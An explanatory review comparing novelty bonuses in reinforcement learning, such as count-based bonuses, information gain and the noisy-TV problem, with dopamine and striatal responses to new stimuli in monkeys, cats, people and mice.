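# Novelty bonuses in machine learning and novelty detection in the brain

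## Novelty, surprise and rewards that an agent gives itself

A novelty bonus is an amount that a learning machine adds to its reward, or to its estimate of how good a situation is, when it meets something it has rarely met before. Engineers use these bonuses to make artificial agents explore, as animals already do. *Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain* (Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust, 2019) reports that human infants prefer things unlike those they have already encountered, even when nothing pleasant follows, and that over 100 species, from reptiles to monkeys, show similar preferences. Many neurons also respond more strongly to a new stimulus than to a familiar one. Neuroscientists have used the idea of a novelty bonus to explain some of these responses, and engineers have based algorithms on findings about human curiosity. How closely the bonuses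 resemble the brain's responses to novelty depends partly on the meaning of a few terms that both fields use loosely.

### Reward, value and the temporal-difference error

Novelty bonuses are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. The agent is always in some state, such as a square of a maze. It takes an action, moves to another state and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

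Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, separate reward from value. Reward is what the agent gets now. The value of a state is the total reward it can expect from that state onwards, so a bare corridor that leads to food has no reward and a high value. Agents choose by value, and they have to learn it. One of the main methods compares two successive predictions:

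δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

V(Sₜ) is the value the agent predicted a moment ago, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that just arrived, and V(Sₜ₊₁) is the value it predicts now. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The result, δₜ, is the temporal-difference error, and the agent corrects V(Sₜ) by adding a fraction of this error to it.

The textbook's chapter on *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates this with a drive home. A driver leaves the office expecting a 30-minute journey. Five minutes later, at the car, it is raining, and the driver now expects another 35 minutes. If minutes stand in for reward and nothing is discounted, the error is 5 + 35 − 30 = 10. The driver can raise the estimate for "leaving the office" without waiting to get home. The motorway then takes 15 minutes and leaves 15 to go, where the driver had expected 35 in total, so the next error is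 15 + 15 − 35 = −5. When events match the prediction, the error is zero. Dopamine neurons respond to rewards in much the same way, with bursts and dips of firing that last a fraction of a second, and this is how the equation came into neuroscience.

### Why random exploration fails

An agent that wants reward should repeat what has worked, but it can only discover what works by trying other things. The textbook's *Introduction* describes this trade-off between exploration and exploitation as still unresolved after decades of mathematical study. The simplest approach is to act at random some of the time, which works when rewards are common.

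Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, give a small maze where it does not. The maze is a grid of N rows and N columns. The agent starts in the top left corner, and every move takes it down one row and either left or right. A chest in the bottom right corner holds a treasure worth 1 or a bomb that costs 1, and the agent reaches it only by going right every single time. An agent that moves at random does so with probability (1/2)ᴺ. With 4 rows that is one episode in 16, and with 10 rows one in 1,024. With 50 rows the expected wait is 2⁵⁰ episodes, or about 1.1 quadrillion. (The paper has "over a quintillion", which is a thousand times too many.)

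Until the agent has opened the chest, learning from reward makes it less likely to get there. Each step right along the diagonal carries a penalty of 0.01/N, and this is the only feedback the agent gets, so it learns to go left. An agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it finds otherwise learns the best policy within N episodes.

The difficulty extends beyond this artificial grid. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) derives the same exponential growth for a corridor in which one wrong step ends the episode, and compares this corridor to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game known for its rare rewards. In tasks with many steps and few rewards, people reach the goal up to a hundred times faster than agents that search randomly, as Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues report in *Curiosity-driven exploration* (2023), a review of the neuroscience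 and the models.

### A bonus inside the value equation

What the agent in the grid lacks is a reason to go somewhere before any reward has turned up there. A novelty term supplies one. Jaegle and colleagues write the value of a state as

V(s) = maxₐ [R(s,a) + γ E V(s′) + β N(s)]

R(s,a) is the reward the agent expects from action a in state s, and E V(s′) is the expected value of the next state. These two terms make up the classic Bellman equation, which defines value in terms of the value one step later. The added term is N(s), the novelty of the state, and β sets the weight of novelty relative to reward. In a small maze, the agent can count its visits to each state and use, for instance, N(s) = 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits so far.

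A state's value depends on the value of the next state, so novelty spreads backwards. Suppose that a square three steps away has novelty 1, all nearer squares are fully familiar, and there are no rewards. With γ = 0.9, the agent's present square is worth 0.9³β, or about 0.73β, and moving towards the new square is worth more than moving away from it. The agent needs this foresight to explore the grid. Osband and colleagues show that an agent that seeks only immediate information stops exploring the grid as soon as it knows what its first moves do. An agent that steers for squares it has never visited reaches at least one new square per episode. The 50-row grid has 1,275 reachable squares, so this agent gets to the chest within 1,275 episodes, which is slower than the optimist's 50 but still feasible.

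The same idea can be written as a sum of rewards, r = rᵉ + βrⁱ. The extrinsic reward rᵉ comes from the environment, such as food, money or game points. The agent generates the intrinsic reward rⁱ itself. Tallies stop working when states are camera images or game screens, because these hardly ever repeat exactly. Engineers then estimate a "pseudo-count" of how often the agent has seen something similar. Other methods drop counting and reward a different quantity, the agent's errors in predicting what happens next.

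### Novelty and surprise

*Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) argues that researchers on machines and on brains often treat the two words as synonyms and so lose a useful distinction. In its account, something is novel if the agent compares it with memory and finds no record of it or of anything close enough. Something is surprising if it differs from what the agent predicted, usually for a particular moment, whether or not it is new. The paper gives the example of someone who clicks the unlock button on a car key and is surprised to find the door still locked, even though a locked car door is nothing new.

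To distinguish novelty from surprise, Modirshanechi and colleagues compare two sequences of the sounds A and B. One repeats AAAB forever, and the other is random, with a 75% chance of A each time. B is rarer in both, so it is more novel. A common measure of surprise is −log₂ P, where P is the probability that the listener gave to the sound just before hearing it. In the random sequence, surprise is 2 bits for B and 0.4 bits for A. In the repeating sequence, it is zero for both once the listener knows the pattern.

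Experiments that neuroscientists describe as tests of novelty often mix novelty with surprise. In a standard design, people listen to a run of identical tones with an occasional odd sound, such as a cow's moo, while electrodes on the scalp pick up a wave called the novelty P3. Barto and colleagues point out that the listeners have all heard a moo before, so the sound is surprising but not novel. They make a similar point about dopamine neurons, whose "novelty" responses to simple lights and tones they prefer to call responses to surprise.

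They also object to a definition popular with engineers, in which an observation is novel if a statistical model gives it a low probability. An event that happened once, years ago, gets a low probability but may still be vividly familiar. The objection also applies to several machine novelty bonuses, including pseudo-counts, because they are calculated from such a probability.

Novelty does not seem to always bring surprise, though Barto and colleagues think it may. They argue that an animal that is always expecting something cannot have been expecting a thing it has never met. But a visitor to a gallery expects the next room to hold unfamiliar pictures, and Modirshanechi and colleagues allow for stimuli that are new but predicted. They also report that the novelty P3 is much smaller when people expect the new item than when they do not, so expectation matters even when items are equally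 new.

Behavioural evidence also suggests that novelty and surprise are separate signals. *Novelty is not surprise* fits a learning model to people's long sequences of choices and finds that surprise alters how fast they learn, while novelty drives where they explore. Some recent engineering work also separates the two. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) treats rarely visited states and prediction errors as complementary guides for agents that learn from images.

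### Information gain, learning progress and the noisy TV

A new or surprising observation need not teach the agent anything. Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the world:

IG = Σ p(h) log₂ [p(h)/q(h)]

Here q(h) is the probability the agent gave hypothesis h before the observation, p(h) is the probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. If two hypotheses are equally probable, an observation that shows which one is true has an information gain of one bit. An observation that both hypotheses made equally unlikely has an information gain of zero, however surprising it was. Some authors confusingly call this quantity "Bayesian surprise". Learning progress is the speed at which prediction errors shrink, or in its simplest form the error before an update minus the error after it. It is closely related to information gain. In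 *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, their version of learning progress is zero exactly when information gain is zero.

These measures matter because of the noisy TV problem, in which a curious agent is drawn to a source of endless randomness from which it can learn nothing. For example, a television might jump to one of 32 channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. An agent rewarded with −log₂ P for each observation receives 5 bits per press. Even a perfect model of the television can predict the next channel with a probability of only 1 in 32, so the rewards never stop. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put a television in a virtual maze and found that this kind of randomness can be a problem for agents rewarded for prediction error. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) reproduces the problem with a handful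 of states and episodes of eight steps. Once the weight on curiosity reaches 4, the agent reliably watches the television instead of collecting the real reward.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the noisy-TV problem and its first remedy to the same year. The remedy was to reward the agent for reducing its prediction errors over time. Its errors in predicting the television do not shrink, so watching soon earns no reward. An agent that seeks information gain loses interest for the same reason. Count-based novelty bonuses do not protect an agent if the screen keeps showing new pictures. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) includes both novelty seekers and surprise seekers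 among the agents that stay attracted to noise.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that information gain is always the right reward for exploration. In its example, an agent must choose permanently between two modes of a machine. The first mode reveals whether an alarm will ever ring and then switches off a randomly flickering display. The second keeps the display running and never reveals whether the alarm will ring. The first is better exploration, because the agent already knows the display's odds and could generate such flicker itself. Yet over 64 steps or more, the best policy under a count bonus is to watch the display, and the same is true under a standard reward for surprise. Some information-gain rewards also favour worse policies, but the total information gained is a reliable guide when there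 are finitely many possible worlds and the agent does not discount the future.

### Three questions for comparing a bonus with a brain

Comparisons usually start from the fact that a machine's novelty bonus and some neural responses both shrink as a thing becomes familiar, but the two may not shrink in the same way. A bonus of 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, halves between the first visit and the fourth, halves again by the sixteenth, and never recovers. Novelty for an animal, as Modirshanechi and colleagues define it, rises again with forgetting and is lower for anything that resembles a familiar thing. A neural response that vanishes by the third presentation, or returns the next morning, matches the count-based bonus only loosely.

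Even a perfect match on the curve would not show that the signal acts as a reward, in the sense that the animal works for it or goes back for more. Responses that favour new or unexpected things are so widespread in the brain that they can hardly all be rewards. In one set of recordings from macaques, all 22 brain regions examined had at least some neurons that responded more to pictures that were surprising, or both new and surprising. When an animal is near a new object, dopamine release in one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, goes with avoiding the object. Animals with damage to the perirhinal cortex or the hippocampus, areas that contain novelty-selective neurons, still turn towards new things but have trouble recognising old ones, which suggests that those neurons serve memory.

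An event can also be rewarding without being novel. Animals will press a bar just to turn on a light. Turning a light off presents nothing new, yet Barto and colleagues note that it is about as rewarding.

It remains unclear whether a similar computation or circuit produces the novelty signal in brains and machines. A response that falls with repetition is poor evidence of similarity, because many mechanisms can produce one. Jaegle and colleagues list several candidates for repetition suppression, the weaker response of sensory neurons to a repeated stimulus. It might come from adaptation passed up through successive stages of vision, from changed connections within one area, or from feedback from a higher area. Behaviour does not settle the question either, because a bonus-driven agent could predict an animal's choices quite well even if the animal's circuits work differently. The standard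 machine-learning method adds novelty to extrinsic reward and learns from the sum, whereas neurons in a parietal area that directs a macaque's gaze respond to novelty independently of the reward on offer. Modirshanechi and colleagues take this and similar findings as evidence for separate pathways that meet only when the animal chooses.

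## Dopamine responses to new stimuli as an exploration bonus

Most dopamine neurons lie in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the substantia nigra and the ventral tegmental area, and they release dopamine in the striatum and the frontal cortex. *Predictive Reward Signal of Dopamine Neurons* (Schultz, 1998) reviews recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. Many of the responses fit the temporal-difference error well. About 75% of the neurons fire a burst when the monkey's hand touches a hidden piece of food. Once the monkey has learned that a light or sound comes before a drop of juice, the neurons burst at the light or sound and no longer respond to the juice. If the juice fails to come, their firing drops below its normal rate at the time the juice was due. If the juice comes half a second late, their firing drops at the usual time and they burst when the juice arrives.

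Suppose the juice is worth 2. After learning, the signal raises the predicted value from 0 to 2, so the error at the signal is 2. When the juice arrives, the prediction falls back to 0, and the error is 2 + 0 − 2 = 0. If no juice arrives, the error is 0 + 0 − 2 = −2.

Dopamine neurons also respond to new stimuli that predict no reward. According to Schultz, a small light has hardly any effect, but a bright flash or the sudden opening of a box causes bursts that take up to 100 trials to fade. Loud clicks, or large pictures right in front of the animal, still produce a measurable response after more than 1,000 trials. A dip in firing often follows the burst. *Burst activity of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons is elicited by sensory stimuli* (Horvitz, Stewart and Jacobs, 1997) reports the same pattern in cats that heard clicks and saw flashes unpaired with reward. Bursts became more than five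 times as likely, and then the neurons briefly burst less than usual.

If dopamine neurons signalled only errors in reward prediction, they should not respond to these stimuli, because no reward arrives and the animal has no reason to predict one. Kakade and Dayan (2000) proposed in *Dopamine Bonuses* that the extra firing is an exploration bonus, which the neurons transmit on top of the reward error. They set out the theory at greater length in *Dopamine* (2002). The theory has two versions of the bonus, which predict different patterns of bursts and dips in firing.

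### A bonus added to the reward

The novelty bonus treats novelty as if it were a reward:

δ(t) = r(t) + n(x(t),T) + v(t+1) − v(t)

Here x(t) is the state at time t within a trial, T is the trial number, and n is the state's novelty, which falls from trial to trial. Each time step represents about 50 milliseconds. There is no discount factor because v predicts the total reward remaining in the trial.

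Kakade and Dayan's results hold only if the animal receives the bonus when it enters the new state. The error on each step is the bonus for the state just entered, plus the value of that state, minus the value of the state before. The value before the stimulus is 0 because the animal cannot predict when the stimulus will come.

If a novelty bonus lasts for one step and shrinks as 1/T, where T is the trial number, and there is no reward, the prediction error when the stimulus appears is 1 on the first trial, 0.5 on the second and 0.04 on the 25th. Learning cannot remove this error because the bonus arrives with the stimulus and nothing earlier predicts either. Juice, by contrast, stops causing a burst because a signal comes before it. The value of the stimulus covers only what comes after the bonus, which is nothing, so the neurons should burst without a dip. The burst should fade at the same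 rate as the novelty signal.

If the brain needs a little longer to work out that something is new, the bonus might last for two steps. The first step of the stimulus then predicts the bonus on the second. In this example, the bonus starts at 1 and is multiplied by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74, on each trial, and the learning rate is 0.3, as in Kakade and Dayan's simulations. On trial 1 both prediction errors are 1, and the animal raises the value of the first step by 0.3 × 1. On trial 2 the first error is 0.74 + 0.30 = 1.04 and the second is 0.74 − 0.30 = 0.44, which raises the value to 0.43. By trial 4 the value has reached 0.47 while the bonus has dropped to 0.41, so the second error is −0.06. This negative error is the dip, which is deepest on trial 7, at −0.18, and has almost gone by trial 20.

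The dip appears because novelty fades faster than the animal's prediction of it. If the bonus stayed at 1, the value of the first step would climb to 1, the second error would settle at 0, and there would be no dip.

### A bonus that cancels itself

A bonus added to reward can distract an agent from the reward itself, and Kakade and Dayan mention reports of agents that search too much. Their other version, the shaping bonus, comes from work by Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999. It gives each state a fixed score φ, which is high for states that deserve exploring, and adds only the change in score:

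δ(t) = r(t) + φ(x(t+1)) − φ(x(t)) + v(t+1) − v(t)

An animal gains 1 when it enters a room with a score of 1 and loses 1 when it leaves. A round trip earns nothing, so the bonus cannot make a poor route permanently look better than a good one, but it does make the room attractive early on. A fixed shaping bonus has the same effect as giving every new state a high starting value, as with the optimistic agent in the treasure grid.

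Suppose the score is 1 during the first two steps of a stimulus and 0 otherwise. Even without learning, the errors on the first trial are +1 when the stimulus appears, 0 on the next step, and −1 on the third step, when the score returns to 0. Learning removes both the positive burst and the negative dip, because the learned value of the two steps falls to −1 and exactly cancels the score. The table compares this with the two-step novelty bonus at the same learning rate of 0.3.

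| Trial | Novelty bonus: size | Error, step 1 | Error, step 2 | Shaping bonus: error, step 1 | Error, step 2 | Error, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 1.04 | 0.44 | 1.00 | −0.30 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.87 | −0.06 | 0.78 | −0.44 | −0.34 |
| 7 | 0.17 | 0.52 | −0.18 | 0.42 | −0.30 | −0.12 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |

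The shaping errors sum to zero on every trial, whereas the novelty errors sum to the bonus given. Kakade and Dayan use this to explain how one signal could carry two kinds of information. The reward errors over a trial sum to the reward received, provided that the predictions start and end at 0. Extra firing that sums to zero does not change this total, so a burst followed by an equal dip does not disrupt reward learning.

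Kakade and Dayan acknowledge that the guarantee holds only while the scores stay fixed, but novelty by definition wears off. If the brain lowered the score of a stimulus as it became familiar, the bonus might distort behaviour. If the score never changes, the response fades only because learning has cancelled it.

A bonus that doesn't change the animal's eventual choices must be useful in some more immediate way. Kakade and Dayan suggest that dopamine release directly triggers unlearned reactions, such as turning towards the stimulus and approaching it. They suggest it may also let the stimulus into working memory until the animal knows what follows from it. Schultz's review offers some support, reporting that dopamine responses to new stimuli last for as long as the monkey keeps moving its eyes towards them.

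### What the recordings can decide

Kakade and Dayan apply both the novelty bonus and the shaping bonus. In monkeys just starting to learn that a signal predicts juice, the signal sometimes causes a small burst without a dip. This could be a novelty bonus or the first trace of learning about the juice. The cats' burst and dip look more like a shaping bonus. A dip on the first trial would favour that explanation, while one that appeared only after several trials would favour the two-step novelty bonus. The cat data do not make clear how the dip developed over early trials.

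Responses that last for 1,000 trials are also hard to explain. With a learning rate of 0.3, the responses in both versions nearly vanish by trial 20. Kakade and Dayan can slow the decay of the novelty signal, or assume that the animal learns nothing when the bonus arrives, in which case the burst and dip repeat unchanged indefinitely. Either assumption would make the model fit, but these recordings provide little independent support for either.

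The responses in cats may not reflect novelty at all. Horvitz (1998), in *VTA DA Neuronal Activity*, reports that 13 of 15 neurons responded to clicks and 9 of 12 to flashes over series of 50 or 100 presentations. By the end of such a series, the stimulus is hardly new. Louder clicks, between 58 and 80 decibels, made a burst more likely. When milk followed the click, the burst lasted longer in three of the five neurons tested. Horvitz concludes that dopamine neurons respond to salient events, whether they stand out because of their intensity or because of what they have come to signal. Schultz's small light was new but had hardly any effect, which also suggests that novelty alone is not enough. If novelty bonuses exist in these neurons, their size must depend on the strength of the stimulus as well as on the number of trials.

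### Stimuli that resemble a signal for food

Dopamine neurons also respond to things that merely look like a signal for reward. Kakade and Dayan discuss an experiment from Schultz and Romo's *Dopamine Neurons of the Monkey Midbrain* (1990), in which a monkey faced one box that always held food and another that never did. When the door of the empty box opened, the monkey correctly kept its hand where it was, but its dopamine neurons fired a short burst, followed by a dip of about 100 milliseconds. The monkey was probably not expecting food, because there was no second dip when food would have come.

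Kakade and Dayan explain this without any bonus. They suggest that at the first step, the animal knows only that a door has opened, not which one. If the food is worth 2 and the two doors are equally likely to open, this ambiguous state is worth 1, and the prediction error is +1. At the next step, the animal can tell the doors apart. The value either rises to 2 for the baited door, giving another error of +1, or falls to 0 for the empty one, giving an error of −1. The baited door should therefore produce a lower, longer burst than an unambiguous signal would, and the empty door should produce a burst followed by a dip.

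The same idea explains the neurons' responses in a more complicated version of the task, in which a light signaled which door would open two to three seconds later. The neurons responded to the light for the baited box and again when the door opened. The monkey already knew from the light that food was coming, but it did not know exactly when until the door opened. In a related task with a fixed delay, the neurons responded only to the earlier signal, as the model predicts.

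This explanation could also cover some of the supposed novelty responses. Schultz notes that dopamine neurons respond to new stimuli that resemble ones the animal has learned about. In a monkey with months of training, a burst at a new picture might reflect the monkey's brief uncertainty about whether the picture predicts juice, rather than a novelty bonus. The responses in Horvitz's cats are harder to explain this way, because their neurons responded to the click before it had ever signalled milk.

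### Sutton's bonus for neglected actions

Kakade and Dayan looked for another kind of bonus in the dopamine data but did not find it. Sutton had proposed this bonus in 1990, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, for agents in a changing world. His program learns a model of a maze and practises on the model between real moves. For each action in each state, it records n, the number of time steps since it last tried that action there. When it updates the action's value, it adds a bonus of ε√n to the reward, where ε is a constant. The bonus is 10ε after 100 steps and 100ε after 10,000. Kakade and Dayan describe it as proportional to the time itself, without the square root. Unlike a count-based bonus, it keeps growing until the agent tries the action again.

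Sutton had three programs learn a long route through a maze, then opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps, leaving the long route intact. Only the program with the bonus found the shortcut. In another test, he blocked a short route after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. A program without the bonus also adapted to this change, presumably because its usual route no longer led to the reward. The program with the bonus kept checking for changes, which slightly lowered its rate of reward before the shortcut opened. In a maze that never changed, it would eventually do worse than a program without the bonus. In *Exploration Bonuses and Dual Control*, Dayan and Sejnowski later derived such bonuses from a statistical model of uncertainty about the world and tested them in mazes with moveable barriers.

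If dopamine neurons signaled Sutton's bonus, their response to a familiar stimulus should grow with the time since the animal last encountered it. Kakade and Dayan saw no evidence of such a continuing bonus. This did not surprise them, because the monkeys' tasks gave little scope for trading exploration against reward. An animal gains nothing by checking other levers if it already knows which one brings juice and this doesn't change. The recordings therefore provide little evidence about whether the brain has such a bonus.

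### Brain-imaging tests in people

Kakade and Dayan based their theory on data from animals that mostly were not choosing between new and familiar options, so it remained unclear whether the dopamine signal was related to exploration. Two functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) experiments in people tested parts of the theory.

If novelty works like a reward, a signal that predicts something new should come to excite the midbrain as a signal for juice does. In *Anticipation of novelty recruits reward system and hippocampus while promoting recollection*, Wittmann, Bunzeck and colleagues (2007) tested this with 15 adults. The participants first saw five landscape photographs eight times each. In the scanner, a yellow or blue square then predicted, with 75% accuracy, whether the next picture would be one of these five or a new one. There were 480 trials, and each new picture appeared only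 once.

If a new picture earns a bonus of 1 and a familiar one a bonus of 0, the equation implies that the square that usually precedes new pictures (the novelty square) should acquire a value of 0.75, and the familiarity square a value of 0.25. A new picture should then produce an error of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 after the novelty square and 0.75 after the familiarity square. Consistent with this, midbrain activity was higher after the novelty square than after the familiarity square, and higher for unexpected new pictures than for expected ones. The equation also implies a dip when a familiar picture follows the novelty square, but Wittmann and colleagues do not report one. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two kinds of bonus, because a high starting value for each new picture would also make the novelty square valuable. Participants never saw the picture again, so they never corrected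 its value.

Unlike the midbrain, the hippocampus, which is important for memory, responded to new pictures even when people expected them. In a separate test, 12 people were more likely to remember the moment they saw a new picture, rather than just find the picture familiar, if they had expected it. Anticipating novelty may therefore help memory as well as, or instead of, encouraging exploration.

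Wittmann, Daw and colleagues (2008), in *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans*, studied choices directly. On each of 300 trials, 15 adults chose one of four landscape pictures and won either £1 or nothing. Each picture had its own fixed chance of winning, averaging about one in three, which participants could learn only by choosing it. After about 20 trials on average, another picture took its place. Participants had seen half of the pictures eight times each before the task, without learning anything about their payoffs. New pictures were therefore no more valuable or uncertain than familiar ones, so any preference for them could only be due to their novelty.

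Wittmann and colleagues fitted a learning model that allowed new and familiar pictures to start with different values. The best-fitting starting values averaged £0.41 for new pictures and £0.37 for familiar ones, a novelty bonus of about £0.04. With the model's average settings, a person is about 1.4 times as likely to choose a picture worth £0.41 as one worth £0.37. The effect of novelty varied widely between people, from a bonus of 53% of the familiar picture's starting value to a penalty of 17%.

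Activity in the ventral striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, rose and fell with the ordinary reward prediction error. Activity in an overlapping area also followed the additional error that the novelty bonus produces. People whose choices showed a larger bonus had stronger bonus-related activity in the ventral striatum and midbrain.

The bonus in this model is a high starting value, which makes it closer to Kakade and Dayan's shaping bonus than to their novelty bonus. It adds £0.04 to the predicted value when a person first chooses a new picture, and takes £0.04 off the prediction error when the outcome appears. It then shrinks by 23% with each choice, leaving about a penny after five choices. Wittmann and colleagues found a corresponding rise and fall in the striatum and compared it to the burst and dip of dopamine neurons. The resemblance is loose, because the outcome came three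 seconds after the choice, whereas a dopamine neuron's dip follows its burst within a fraction of a second. The scanner also took 3.24 seconds to record each image, which is too slow to detect anything so brief.

Wittmann and colleagues conclude that people use novelty as a stand-in for uncertainty. An earlier gambling study, in which payoffs drifted but the options always looked the same, found no bonus for uncertain options in behaviour or brain activity. Because the drifting payoffs gave people a reason to keep checking, this result is stronger evidence against Sutton's kind of bonus than the monkey data are. Wang, Lak and colleagues (2024) link novelty and uncertainty differently in *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration*. In their model, circuits in the striatum estimate both the average and the spread of the rewards from each action, and brief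 novelty signals from dopamine neurons help the animal explore what it is unsure of.

Neither imaging experiment measured dopamine. fMRI detects changes in blood oxygen, which many kinds of neural activity can cause. Wittmann and colleagues argue that dopamine is still a likely source, because dopamine drugs alter prediction-error signals in the striatum. They also allow that some other region might drive people towards new pictures while the striatum only reflects the choice. Another weakness of the 2007 experiment is that the midbrain responses to the promise of novelty and to unexpected novelty were in slightly different places, so they may come from different neurons. However, *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes an imaging study in which the same midbrain area responded to new pictures but not to rare or unpleasant ones, so salience alone does not explain the human results.

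Drugs provide a more direct test. *Seeking motivation and reward* reports that haloperidol, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, weakens rodents' preference for new things. Dopamine drugs affect overall exploration in people, but *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* (2021) notes that earlier studies had not shown whether the drugs alter novelty seeking, random choice or another strategy.

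Kakade and Dayan's model also treats dopamine as a single signal that is the same throughout the brain. Schultz's monkey recordings seemed to justify this, since most neurons that responded did so in much the same way. Later findings complicate this assumption. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* reports that in mice, dopamine signals to new cues start out opposite in the ventral and posterior parts of the striatum. In monkeys, the zona incerta, another brain structure, contributes to the search for new objects.

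## Dopamine in mice that meet new odours and objects

Kakade and Dayan assumed that dopamine is a single signal. If they were right, a new stimulus should have a similar effect wherever dopamine neurons send their axons, the long fibres through which they release dopamine. Researchers can now test this in mice by recording from one part of the striatum at a time.

### New odours in two parts of the striatum

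In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (2017), Menegas, Babayan and colleagues compared dopamine signals in the ventral striatum with those in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. They gave the dopamine neurons of mice a protein that glows more brightly when the neurons are active, and measured the glow from the axons through implanted optical fibres. They held each thirsty mouse's head in place and released an odour for one second. A second later the mouse received either a drop of water or nothing. In earlier sessions the mice had received only water, at random times, so the first odour was new and unexpected.

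In the tail of the striatum, dopamine axons responded strongly to the first presentation of a new odour (12 mice). In the ventral striatum, the response did not differ from background activity (13 mice). The tail response had shrunk by the sixth to tenth presentations and kept falling over the first 30. Responses to familiar odours stayed constant within a session, so fading fluorescence does not explain the decline in the response to new odours.

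Odours that came before water produced opposite patterns in the tail and the ventral striatum. On the first day, they excited the tail axons more than the water did, but this response had weakened by the seventh day. In the ventral striatum, the response to expected water shrank during the first week, as a reward prediction error should, and a response to the odour appeared only after two weeks of training. Another group of mice, which had practised with a new odour every day for a week, went through the same stages within a single session. Even in these mice, the ventral striatum did not respond to an odour at first, whereas tail axons responded to 91% of new odours.

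If novelty added a bonus to the reward signal, or gave new stimuli a high starting value, the ventral striatum should have responded to the first odour. Menegas and colleagues conclude that the response in the tail of the striatum belongs to a separate system, which may direct attention to stimuli worth learning about. The axons in the tail also responded to water, a quiet tone and an unpleasant puff of air. When expected water did not arrive, activity dipped in the ventral striatum but not in the tail.

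The tail response also depends on more than a count of exposures. It faded more slowly for a new odour followed by an air puff than for one followed by nothing, although the mouse had smelled both equally often.

The recorded glow changes slowly, and Menegas and colleagues acknowledge that it may merge responses that follow each other closely. The burst and dip that Kakade and Dayan's theory predicts for a shaping bonus could therefore partly cancel in the recordings. This makes the missing response in the ventral striatum stronger evidence against a bonus added to reward than against a shaping bonus.

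### How mice approach a new object

A mouse whose head is held still cannot investigate something new or avoid it. In *Striatal dopamine explains novelty-induced behavioral dynamics and individual variability in threat prediction*, Akiti, Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues (2022) let mice roam a square arena 60 centimetres wide. After two days in the empty arena, each mouse found a toy in one corner, and a camera tracked the mouse's nose and tail for 25 minutes a day.

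At first, all 26 mice approached the toy with the nose towards it and the tail behind, then retreated. Researchers call this cautious behaviour risk assessment. Some mice, but not all, later relaxed and let their tails come close to the toy, which Akiti and colleagues count as engagement.

To separate novelty from surprise, the researchers put the toy in the home cages of nine mice for 30 minutes a day before the test. These mice knew the toy but did not expect to find it in the arena. They too approached it cautiously at first, but soon switched to engagement. Nine mice that had never seen the toy stayed cautious for longer. Surprise therefore seems enough to trigger risk assessment, while novelty delays engagement.

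The researchers then used a toxin to kill the dopamine neurons that supply the tail of the striatum. The 17 treated mice still approached cautiously at first, but they spent more time near the toy and exposed their tails more often than 17 mice that received a harmless injection. In another 15 mice, a sensor detected dopamine release in the tail of the striatum at about the moment the mouse was closest to the toy and turned back. Mice with larger responses spent less time near the toy and took longer to engage.

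Dopamine in the tail of the striatum discourages contact with a new object, whereas an exploration bonus should encourage it. Once the researchers accounted for how many approaches the mouse had already made, the amount of dopamine during an approach did not explain that approach. It was still related to the type of approach the mouse made next, which suggests that dopamine helps the mouse learn about the object rather than directly triggering a retreat.

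### Novelty as an initial prediction of threat

Akiti and colleagues explain this behaviour with a model that predicts threat in the way other models predict reward. If P(t) is the threat the mouse predicts at time t, and nothing harmful happens, the temporal-difference error is

δ = γP(t+1) − P(t)

The model gives the new object a positive starting value of P, which acts as a shaping bonus for threat.

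A simplified version shows how avoidance can grow even though the toy never does any harm. Suppose the mouse passes a point near the toy and then reaches it. The predicted threat starts at 0 at the nearby point and 1 at the toy. With a learning rate of 0.3 and no discounting, the first approach raises the nearby prediction to 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.30 and lowers the prediction at the toy to 0.70. The second approach raises the nearby prediction to 0.30 + 0.3 × (0.70 − 0.30) = 0.42. The nearby prediction peaks at 0.44 after the third approach and is close to 0 after the twentieth.

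A mouse that turns away whenever this prediction exceeds 0.4 will approach twice and then stay away, so it cannot learn that the toy is harmless. If the starting value is 0.5 instead of 1, the prediction peaks at 0.22 and the mouse goes on to engage with the toy. Individual differences in the initial dopamine response could therefore lead to lasting differences in behaviour. A shaping bonus for reward has the opposite effect on learning, because it brings the agent back to the place it needs to learn about.

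Uncertainty also affects the model's choices. The variance of the threat estimate starts at 1 and falls to 1/n by the nth approach, so its standard deviation is 1/√n, the same formula as a count-based novelty bonus. In this model, though, uncertainty makes the agent cautious, so it keeps assessing the object until it is confident that the threat is below a threshold. With the published settings, an agent that predicts no threat needs about 50 approaches to become that confident.

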